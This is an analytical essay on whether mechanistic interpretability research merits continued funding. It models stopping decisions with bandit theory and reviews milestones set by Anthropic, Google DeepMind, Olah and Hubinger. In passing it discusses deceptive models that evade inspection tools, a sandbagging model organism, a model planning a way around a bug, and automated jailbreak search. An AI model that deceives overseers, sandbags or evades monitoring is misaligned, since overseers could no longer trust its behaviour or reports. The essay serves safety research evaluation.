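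Options also lose their value if nobody ever closes a failing program. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that flexibility comes from being able to abandon a project, not merely from paying for it in installments. In the example above, a funder who continued from habit after learning that behavioral tests still worked would lose 5 units. The expected value would fall from 3 back to −1.5.

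The difficulty of showing that a project has failed has been compared to Karl Popper's point about testing hypotheses. Meeting a goal shows that a project works, but missing it doesn't show that more time, more money or another application would have failed too. Executives with many projects may regard each one as an option, while the careers of a project's managers depend on it. People at one technology company used the name "death row" for projects that management had agreed to end but kept reprieving.

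Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to limit a project's scope and give it milestones and strict deadlines. These limits can end a project that has failed at its original goal but discovered something useful for another. In interpretability, for example, a strict limit on SAEs might have ended the work before anyone used their features to monitor a model's training. But without some limit, a funder shouldn't count on the savings from stopping.

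### A model of silence

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) provides a simple way to work out when to stop experimenting. It models a choice between a safe activity with a known payoff and a risky one that either produces successes at random times or never produces any. For example, a health authority might choose between an established drug and a new one. Every failure of the new drug makes the authority more pessimistic, and a single success shows that the drug works.

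For interpretability, let $p_0$ be the initial chance that the research program is workable. Let $r$ be its arrival rate, the chance per year that a workable program produces its first decision-relevant result. A workable program then has a chance $e^{-rt}$ of producing nothing for $t$ years, while an unworkable one is certain to produce nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the program is workable after $t$ silent years is

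$$p(t)=\frac{p_0e^{-rt}}{p_0e^{-rt}+1-p_0}.$$

Let $v$ be what a result is worth beyond anything other methods would have provided, and let $c$ be what a year of the same effort would achieve elsewhere. A funder who follows the simplest rule continues while $p(t)\,r\,v$ exceeds $c$, or in other words while $p(t)$ is above the cut-off $p^*=c/(rv)$. If $p_0$ starts above the cut-off, the funder stops after

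$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1-p^*}{p^*}\right)$$

years of silence.

Nobody has measured these inputs for interpretability, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.5. At an arrival rate of 0.2, a workable program takes five years on average to produce its first result, and at a rate of 0.05 it takes 20. If $c/v$ is 0.02, a year of effort elsewhere is worth 2% as much as a result.

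| Arrival rate $r$ | Value of other work $c/v$ | Cut-off $p^*$ | Stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% | 11.0 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 20% | 6.9 years |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 40% | 8.1 years |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 80% | Never start |

A funder can have reason to give up sooner on a slower program. When $c/v$ is 0.02, the funder waits 11 years for the faster program and only about eight for the slower one. Confidence in the slower program falls more gradually as years pass without results, but the program starts much closer to its cut-off because each year of work is less likely to produce anything.

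The insurance defense implies that $v$ will rise as models improve, because behavioral tests will catch less. In principle, this rise can offset the effect of years without results. With an arrival rate of 0.2, $p(t)$ falls from 50% to 27% in five years, so $v$ would have to grow by about 13% a year to keep $p(t)\,r\,v$ constant. With a rate of 0.05, growth of less than 3% a year would be enough. But if work on behavioral methods is also becoming more productive, $c$ will rise as well.

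Under the simple rule, the funder stops too early if one success leads to more. Keller and colleagues assume that a workable program keeps producing results at the same rate after the first. The first result then shows that the program works, so its value includes the value of the results that follow. If the funder discounts the future at 5% a year, those later results have a present value of $(rv-c)/0.05$, after subtracting what the effort could have achieved elsewhere. With $r=0.2$ and $c/v=0.02$, that is $3.6v$, so the first result is worth $4.6v$ in total. The cut-off falls from 10% to about 2.2%, and the funder should wait 19 years instead of 11.

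Those extra eight years are the part of the case that depends on option value, but they also depend on the program having unlimited time to use its success. If only two years remained after the first result, the later results would be worth about $0.36v$, a tenth as much, and the best cut-off would be about 7%. Such a deadline therefore removes most of the reason to wait longer than the simple rule allows.

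### Slow programs are harder to refute and less useful

Defenders can explain a period without results by saying that interpretability is slow. In the model, slower progress does make such a period weaker evidence against the program. After five years without results, the chance that the program is workable falls to 27% if $r$ is 0.2, but only to 44% if $r$ is 0.05.

However, a slow program is also less likely to deliver in time. If there are two years left before developers need it, the chance that it produces a result by then is

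$$p(5)\,(1-e^{-2r}).$$

This comes to 8.9% for $r=0.2$ and 4.2% for $r=0.05$. No other constant arrival rate gives a chance above about 9%, because at a lower rate the program probably won't deliver within two years, and at a higher rate it probably would have delivered already. Even someone who started out 90% confident that the program was workable couldn't put the chance above about 31%.

Nobody knows the true arrival rate, and years without results are evidence about that too. Suppose a funder initially gives a 50% chance that the program is unworkable, a 25% chance that it works with a rate of 0.2 results per year, and a 25% chance that it works with a rate of 0.05. After five years without results, these probabilities become about 64%, 12% and 25%. The funder is now less confident that the program works, and thinks it more likely to be slow if it does. The chance of a result within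 the next two years is then about 6%.

A defender could argue for a much higher probability by claiming that the arrival rate is about to rise, perhaps because AI systems will do much of the research. If $r$ was 0.05 during the five years without results and then jumps to 0.5, the chance of a result in the next two years is 27.7%. This position is coherent because it would explain the lack of results so far while leaving hope for future ones.

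Defenders who expect acceleration should also expect the next few years to be much more informative than the last few, because slow progress would no longer explain a lack of results. At a rate of 0.5, two more years without results would reduce the chance that the program is workable from 44% to 22%, a much larger fall than in the previous five years.

Funders might also do better to save much of their money for later if acceleration means that a year of work will soon produce ten times as much. The best reason to fund research now is that it makes the faster work possible. Automated researchers would need model organisms to practice on, measures of success that don't mislead them, and people who can tell whether an explanation is right. This is a good reason to fund those things, but not to fund every current project in the hope that it will produce useful results by itself.

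### Deadlines and adoption delays

A result may need more work before a company can rely on it. Researchers have to measure how often a new tool misses planted flaws, and the people who control a release have to trust it. If there are $T$ years until the tool is needed and adoption takes $d$ years, only results from the next $T-d$ years will be ready. The chance of having one is

$$p(t)\,\left(1-e^{-r(T-d)}\right),$$

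or zero if $d$ is longer than $T$.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ so much that they could support almost any conclusion. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration*, published in September. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. That forecast assumes the technology arrives before 2100 and uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

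These dates give a rough range for the deadline, but none is a forecast of when deceptive systems will defeat behavioral tests, which could happen earlier, later or never. The table assumes five years without results, counted from the start of language-model work in 2021, and again starts from $p_0=0.5$.

| Deadline | $r=0.2$, no delay | $r=0.2$, one-year delay | $r=0.05$, no delay | $r=0.05$, one-year delay |
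|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (about 1.5 years) | 7.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| October 2032 (6 years) | 18.8% | 17.0% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| 2050 (about 24 years) | 26.7% | 26.6% | 30.6% | 29.9% |

A one-year delay makes little difference if the deadline is in 2050, but it removes almost two-thirds of the chance of getting results in time if the deadline is in March 2028. If timelines are short, getting existing tools ready might be more useful than looking for better ones.

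With the 2050 deadline, the slower program is more likely to produce results in time, because five years without results are weaker evidence against it and it still has decades to succeed. People who expect AI to develop slowly can therefore defend interpretability as a slow science, but people who expect powerful AI within two years can't.

Uncertainty about the deadline makes the prospects worse than the average deadline suggests. If a funder gives equal weight to the three deadlines in the table, with an arrival rate of 0.2 and a one-year delay, the average time left after the delay is 9.5 years, which would give a 23% chance of delivery. But averaging the chances of delivery under each deadline gives only 15%. The extra years under the longest deadline add too little to offset the near-certain failure under the shortest, because a workable program would probably have succeeded before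 those extra years began.

The deadline can matter more than the number of years without results in deciding when to stop. With $r=0.2$ and $c/v=0.02$, the program can continue until 2032 under the simple rule. But if developers need the tools by March 2028 and adoption takes a year, anything discovered after March 2027 will be too late. If the deadline is 2050, the lack of results would end the program long before then. Two funders who agree about what interpretability has achieved so far could therefore disagree about its budget because they have different timelines.

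Short timelines don't automatically favor moving effort to other safety research, though, because that research has deadlines too. A new training method that takes ten years to develop would also miss a deadline in 2028, which would lower $c$. Short timelines favor work that can produce results quickly, such as better tests for models that companies are about to release. A tool that arrives too late for the first dangerous systems could still help with later ones, as long as the first ones haven't caused irreversible harm.

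### What the model leaves out

The formula gives every year equal weight, even though the field has grown. In Keller and colleagues' model, the change in belief depends on the total amount of experimentation, not its speed. If effort had doubled every year since 2021, as in the earlier example, the first five years would contain only about 1.9 years of work at the latest year's pace. With an arrival rate of 0.2 at that pace, the chance that the program is workable would be about 40%, compared with 27% if effort had been constant. But if the growth continues, each further year without results will be stronger evidence against the program than the year before.

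The public may also hear about only some of the results. If companies disclosed each result with an independent probability of one half, outsiders watching a program with an arrival rate of 0.2 a year should update as if the rate were 0.1. Five years without a disclosed result would then reduce the chance from 50% to 38%. A company should still use the full rate for its own program, because it knows its unpublished results.

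Funders also benefit from one another's discoveries. Keller and colleagues show that people who can learn from others' experiments do too few of their own, because each would rather let others run them. In the earlier example with later results included, a single funder should stop when the chance that the program is workable falls to about 2.2%. Five funders who cooperate and share everything they learn should continue until it falls to about 0.5%. So if each company sets its interpretability budget alone, the field may give up too soon.

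The model's most serious omission is partial results. It includes only two kinds of program, those that work and those that never produce anything, so the first success proves that a program works. By that standard, the fixes Anthropic made to Mythos Preview's training would have proved in 2026 that interpretability works, but they didn't settle whether it can catch a deceptive model before its release.

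Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* models a risky activity that produces successes at either a high or a low rate, and nobody knows which. Suppose a strong program averages 0.2 results a year, a weak one averages 0.05, and the two are equally likely at the start. If five years pass without a result, the chance that the program is strong falls from 50% to 32%. If there is exactly one result in that time, the chance rises only to 65%, because a weak program could also have produced it.

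Even this version assumes that all results are evidence about the same ability. Fixing a training problem that also appears in transcripts is some evidence that internal tools are useful, but much weaker evidence that they would expose a model that was hiding its aims. A funder could estimate the two separately. The estimate for useful monitoring should have gone up in 2026, while the wait for results that affect release decisions, which began in 2021, continues. Some findings that never changed a decision, such as the high probe scores for the sandbagging model Cedar, should also slightly raise the estimate for exposing hidden aims, but a calculation that counts only decisions would leave them out.

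## What milestones have proponents set, and were they met?

Milestones can show whether a research program is making progress before it changes any release decision. But a milestone can count against a program only if people could agree that the program had missed it. That agreement depends on the milestone having a date, something to count or compare, and a threshold for success. An independent judge and a stated consequence for missing the milestone also help.

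These details affect how much anyone can learn from a success. Suppose a program that works would meet a strict milestone 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would meet it 10% of the time. Meeting the milestone would then multiply the odds that the program works by 6, and missing it would cut them by more than half. If the milestone were so loose that researchers would claim success 95% of the time when the program works and 85% of the time when it doesn't, their claim would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

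### Detecting most problems by 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a personal bet that it would become a more ambitious tool, a dependable diagnostic scan, within five to ten years. The scan would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards. It would also map the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses.

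"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The newsletter AiNews.com chose the first reading, using "before 2027" in the headline of *Anthropic CEO*. That reading puts Anthropic's deadline at the end of December 2026, and the other puts it a year later. Critics who want defenders to accept the verdict should use the later date.

The threshold is also unclear. "Most" suggests more than half, but nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's problems. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and a similar method could work here. If behavioral auditors find 40 problems in a model, and interpretability researchers working separately find 20, of which 16 are also on the behavioral list, then the interpretability researchers have found 40% of the behavioral auditors' problems. If the two methods are independent, 40% is also an estimate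 of the share of all problems that interpretability finds, and the model has about 50 problems in total. If both methods tend to find the same easy problems, the true share is lower. A developer could publish this comparison today for any model it audits.

Public evidence in December 2026 does not show that Anthropic has reached the goal. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best behavioral tools. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment by what a reasonable person with full understanding of a model would object to. It adds that this understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". This is weak evidence, because Amodei's goal does not require full understanding. Anthropic's roadmap is stronger evidence. In February 2026, with at most 22 months left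 to reach Amodei's goal, the company had only moderate confidence that it could meet a much easier interpretability goal by October.

Nanda's pessimism counts more against the longer-term scan. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. However, a tool might detect most problems without such understanding.

Amodei thought scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He did not say that Anthropic would hold a model back if the scans weren't ready. He also did not say that missing the 2027 goal would make him less confident about the five-to-ten-year forecast, but it should somewhat, because the easier goal is a step toward the harder one. Otherwise a defender could respond to a missed 2027 goal by pointing to the later date, without conceding anything.

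### Anthropic's goal for October 2026

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap as a "forcing function" that helps its departments coordinate, and warns that the goals may change. One of the first goals, from February 19, 2026, was "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of October 1. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

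Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has completed or changed, gives the full wording. Anthropic would keep the public Constitution up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and run systematic alignment assessments of its models that used both interpretability and other techniques. It would "aim to" use interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is very close to the prediction that follows from the portfolio defense.

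The company also planned to search thoroughly for flaws in its arguments for a model's alignment, partly by running its assessments on model organisms designed to defeat them. It would assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public, and any internal model that posed new risks within a reasonable period after employees started using it.

Anthropic was highly confident about the parts of the goal that did not involve interpretability and moderately confident about those that did. It warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the release schedule allowed. If so, even a correct analysis could come too late to affect the release.

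In July, Anthropic clarified when it had to update the public Constitution but left the interpretability goal unchanged. It retired the whole goal on October 19, 18 days after the target date, explaining that it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had red-teamed its alignment arguments with model organisms, though less extensively than intended.

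### Did interpretability add signal?

Anthropic's retirement note shows that the company uses interpretability regularly, but not that interpretability adds useful information. A company that believes in interpretability would probably include it in every system card even if behavioral tests had already revealed everything important, so its inclusion is little evidence that it adds anything.

The note is evidence against one of Anthropic's worries. A system card normally comes out with the model, so if every recent card includes interpretability, the techniques have been fast enough to produce at least some results before a public release. That is an improvement for a field whose results critics expected to arrive too late, although the researchers may have achieved it by using quicker techniques.

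The content of the interpretability findings is better evidence that Anthropic met its goal than their inclusion in the cards. Some findings revealed things that the models' written output did not, such as the activation of a guilt feature while Mythos Preview planned a valid way around a bug. Anthropic probably met the goal if it required only that interpretability sometimes reveal something new. The goal may instead have required more information than behavioral tests would have produced with similar resources. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met that standard, because it has not published the comparison. It also never said how much signal would be "meaningful".

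Anthropic did apply this kind of test to another part of the same goal. It checked a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution and found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. A later check on another sample also found nothing. Anthropic could report on interpretability the same way, by listing what internal methods found that other methods had missed. Interpretability might well do better than the data check did, but readers can't tell from the published note.

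The same roadmap includes a security goal that people can grade. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. It had moderate confidence in this goal too. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system beat the humans in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

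The security result is weaker because Anthropic judged its own success and reported results only for safeguards against biological weapons, although the goal also covered chemical ones. But Anthropic specified a rival method and what the new method had to achieve, so readers can tell what would have counted as failure. An interpretability goal could be set the same way, using a contest between auditors who have internal tools and auditors who don't.

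Fair test cases for interpretability are harder to find because auditors have to rely mostly on planted flaws. The shortfall matters because Anthropic's red-teaming could have supplied more fair cases.

### What retiring the goal leaves to check

Anthropic's roadmap states no penalty for missing a goal, and the company judges its own progress. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes the company's review of its progress on the roadmap. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version of the roadmap, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it did not.

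thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. In his review of the August report, he predicts that if a model crossed a risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a competitor would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants them to need much stronger reasons when the rule is about to affect them.

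Retiring the October goal after its date had passed raises the same suspicion. Anthropic had said it would try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it couldn't carry them out. A more charitable explanation is that the goal combined a publishing schedule, a data review, behavioral tests and interpretability, so a single verdict on it would have meant little and splitting it up would make sense. Anthropic also volunteered the shortfall in red-teaming, which a company trying to hide a failure might have left out. The retirement will look like an improvement in the milestone if Anthropic's next alignment goals include a comparison between internal and behavioral methods, and like a retreat if they leave out interpretability.

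As of October 19, Anthropic had not replaced the goal. It retained only the promise to publish updates to the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to consistently carry out "systematic alignment audits" by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams. It thinks this automation could happen as soon as early 2027. It does not say what interpretability must contribute to the audits.

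Outsiders can check future system cards for evidence that interpretability added information, and future Risk Reports for detection rates on planted flaws. This will be harder for models that Anthropic never releases, since interpretability results in other models' system cards give no assurance about a model without a system card. According to thezvi, the August report describes a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends to use only internally.

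Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than such evaluators usually get. It set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments can support this access and protect the evaluators' independence. Embedded evaluators could see whether an internal finding changed anyone's mind about a release, which outsiders can't learn from a system card.

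### Earlier milestones without dates

Some older milestones are easier to check, although they had no deadlines. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to start mechanistic interpretability, once ranked the ways it could improve safety. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recorded the list in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The top item was inspecting a model before deployment, discarding it if it had learned something dangerous, and trying again. That would be a rung 5 decision, and no developer has publicly made one on the basis of interpretability. The idea also required that the model not be actively deceiving the tools, which weakens its use as insurance.

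In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) described a more ambitious sequence of steps. Researchers would first have to solve superposition, so that they could identify a model's features, and then find ways to analyze very large models. With a complete set of features, they might be able to check everything a model could do and support claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

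Researchers have made partial progress on the first two steps. SAEs work on large models, but the features they found were far from a complete set. Google DeepMind's team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the error in methods like SAEs "shows no signs of going away". Researchers therefore can't yet complete the final step, because a claim about what a model will never do has to cover the part of the model that remains unexplained.

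Olah gave no date, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise. He also argued that a young field does better when researchers follow their own taste than when they reason backward from safety goals. Someone who agrees with him can support interpretability as basic science, but can't cite his sequence as evidence that the tools will be ready for a particular model.

In 2022, Hubinger proposed a more detailed sequence in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. It distinguishes what he calls best-case transparency (understanding a chosen part of a model) from worst-case transparency (ruling out a property everywhere in the model). It also separates deceptive models, which he defines as those that understand their training and try to manipulate it, from non-deceptive ones.

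| Level | What researchers or developers could do if they reached it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the main parts of most trained models |
| 2 | Explain most of the main changes that happen during training |
| 3 | Train a chosen part of a model to look right to the tools, and get a part that really is right |
| 4 | Reliably tell whether a property exists anywhere in a non-deceptive model |
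| 5 | Explain how training produced that property in a non-deceptive model |
| 6 | Reliably train a non-deceptive model to have or lack the property |
| 7 | Detect deception, and explain how it developed, in a model that is trying to evade the tools |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

Hubinger expected level 7 to be harder than level 6, because a deceptive model may be a more intelligent opponent than a training process. Even a deceptive model that doesn't know how the tools work might, for instance, decide to behave well until something very unusual happens, and then reconsider.

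Levels 4 and 5 have a related problem, because a developer who can inspect only non-deceptive models needs another way to know that a model isn't deceptive before relying on the result. Hubinger thought level 6 might avoid this if developers could train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, but they would have to be sure that a model could not deceive them without it.

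By this ordering, the insurance defense requires level 7, or level 6 together with a reliable precondition for deception. Meeting Amodei's 2027 goal might achieve neither. A tool that detected 90% of a model's problems would satisfy "most", but it would be poor insurance if the other 10% included deception.

The field has not completed even level 1. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach". At level 2, researchers have explained a few changes during training, such as the appearance of induction heads, but Anthropic struggled to trace Mythos Preview's misbehavior to particular internal changes. Hubinger recommended auditing games to work on level 4 without waiting for the lower levels. In these games so far, tools that inspect model internals have found some planted flaws, but not reliably.

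The sequence is more useful for measuring how far the field has to go than for judging when it has failed. Hubinger admitted that it was very unclear what "really solved" would mean for a level, and he expected researchers to solve parts of different levels in various orders. A defender can therefore cite progress on some level in almost any year.

### Google DeepMind's ten-year horizon

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years, or by around 2035. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives extra weight to work that could do so within two to five years, because powerful AI might arrive that soon. It does not define what benefits the field as a whole should produce, so the ten-year figure is a guide to choosing projects rather than a test of interpretability.

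The team uses stricter tests for individual projects. It measures progress with proxy tasks, problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected on future ones. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a model organism and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. A proxy task is good if success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the larger aim. The team wants researchers to judge ambitious reverse engineering the same way.

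For exploratory projects, the team aims to get a good signal within two weeks and drops a direction that shows no promise. It advises researchers who want more time to set a new limit, and to do so only once. Disappointing results also led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that a ten-year limit creates a sense of scarcity that steers people away from important science. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 steering work, is also wary of relying too heavily on objective tasks. He finds them useful for validating a final result but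 not particularly helpful while exploring.

Lindsey's experience suggests that researchers don't need a milestone to guide their daily work. But funders still need one to judge whether the work succeeded, and a task that researchers use only at the end can be that milestone.

### The milestones compared

The security goal is not an interpretability milestone, but the table includes it for comparison.

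| Milestone | Date | Measure | Threshold | Independent judge | Consequence of missing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah: discard a dangerous model after inspecting it | None | Developers' decisions | One case | None | None | No public case |
| Olah: support claims such as "a model will never lie" | None | None | A complete set of features | None | None | Not met |
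| Hubinger: level 4 | None | Auditing games | "Reliably" | None | None | Not met |
| Hubinger: level 7 | None | None | "Always reliably" | None | None | Not met |
| Amodei: detect most model problems | "By 2027" | None | "Most" | None | None | Not shown; up to a year left |
| Amodei: dependable diagnostic scan | 2030 to 2035 | None | "High probability" | None | None | Too early to judge |
| Google DeepMind's team: work that pays off | About 2035 | Proxy tasks | Varies by project | None | Drop the direction, for individual projects | Too early to judge |
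| Anthropic: signal beyond behavioral methods | October 1, 2026 | None | "Meaningful" | None | None | Retired without a verdict on added signal |
| Anthropic: automated search for jailbreaks (security) | January 1, 2027 | Comparison with bug bounty findings | Match or exceed them | None | None | Met, according to Anthropic |

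## Which failure signs would count against the program?

Most of these milestones have no clear threshold, so funders also need to know what failure would look like. Interpretability has many methods, and one can fail while others keep working, so a case for closing the program needs more than a list of disappointing methods.

### How many failed methods make a failed program?

Early methods often fail even in research programs that eventually succeed. Let $q$ be the probability that a method fails if the program is sound, and suppose every method fails if the program is unsound. After $n$ independent failures and no successes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the program is sound by $q^n$.

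Suppose the odds start out even. If $q$ is 0.8, five failures lower the probability that the program is sound from 50% to about 25%, and it takes ten to get below 10%. If $q$ is 0.5, it takes only four to get below 10%. The number of failures needed therefore depends on what supporters expected beforehand. People who said a method would probably work should lose confidence faster when it fails than people who called it a long shot.

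Methods that fail for the same reason should count as roughly one failure, because anyone who understood one could have predicted the others. The formula also applies only to goals that no method has reached. Probes and steering have been useful, so it doesn't apply to interpretability as a whole. But nobody has reverse-engineered a frontier model well enough to check it for deception, so failures do count against that goal.

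### The case from past failures

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability has already failed often enough to count against it. Their AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), lists five efforts that caused excitement and then disappointment.

Feature visualization, from 2015, makes pictures of whatever most activates a neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to recognizable things such as whiskers, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to interpret. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, but the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers.

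In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern, but it vanished when they used another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the fifth disappointment. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

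These are probably fewer than five independent failures of reverse engineering. Feature visualization and the BERT study both ran into the problem that single neurons don't match single concepts. Saliency maps show which parts of an input matter, but they don't explain how a model computes its answer. That leaves about three failures: reading single neurons, tracing the Chinchilla circuit, and SAEs. With $q=0.8$, three failures would lower the probability from 50% to 34%.

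Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that we should expect such failures to continue. They think complex systems, including AI models, are like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. So a short explanation has to leave out edge cases, which are often where the danger is.

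This is a good argument against explaining a whole model briefly. It is weaker against answering one question about a model, since an auditor who wants to know whether the model recognizes tests doesn't need to understand how it conjugates French verbs. But an auditor who wants to rule out deception has to worry about everything the explanation omits, so the argument counts much more against certifying that a model isn't deceptive than against detecting deception in one that is.

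They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability, but not ending it, and planning on the assumption that it won't work. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes behavior by amplifying or suppressing them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Because the approach overlaps heavily with probes and steering, their case against reverse engineering doesn't apply to much of interpretability.

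### What Potts counts as success

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, gives a more favorable account. He responds to the argument from complexity by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. However, complete access makes experiments easier without making the explanation any shorter, so his reply doesn't answer the point about compression.

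His list of practical contributions is more persuasive. In 2013, researchers used a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier than any other at the time. He also lists the architectures inspired by induction heads, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved image models. Studies of how models keep track of word positions helped engineers build models that accept very long inputs. Work on cause and effect inside networks improved steering.

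Only the work on steering has much to do with safety decisions, because evaluators can use steering to test a model. The other contributions made models more capable or more efficient. They support the case for interpretability as basic science, but they are little evidence that it will catch a deceptive model.

Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and says that all major innovations in AI depend on it. Interpretability could hardly fail under such a broad definition, and its successes would be little help in deciding whether to fund SAEs or circuit tracing.

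Potts concedes the point about safety. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to. Anthropic has since used SAE features to fix training problems in Mythos Preview, which gives him a modest one.

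If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams of adversarial testers in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to break down eventually. So he accepts the insurance defense, though he agrees with critics about interpretability's record.

### How Google DeepMind tested SAEs

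The best-documented case of interpretability researchers failing their own test and changing their plans comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team, who published their results in March 2025, reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as ambitious as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some useful task easier.

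The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns, provided the features match the concepts that matter.

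Researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets that used different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful. For example, a user might quote a dangerous request and ask the model to repeat it in capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

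This is partly because SAEs discard information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the loss seem negligible.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data for every probe. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that detected question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. A linear probe trained on the original data might have learned the same shortcut and then done worse on unfamiliar data. But Smith and colleagues thought simpler methods could probably have found the problem too.

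They didn't think this result alone was enough to change direction. Harmful intent might be a vague concept that even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate, and they were no longer sure that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting poor-quality data. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

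Google DeepMind's team therefore lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. It turned to comparing models before and after training, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason in writing. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had overinvested in SAEs, but they still wanted some people to work on them and said they might return to SAEs if researchers solved some of the core problems.

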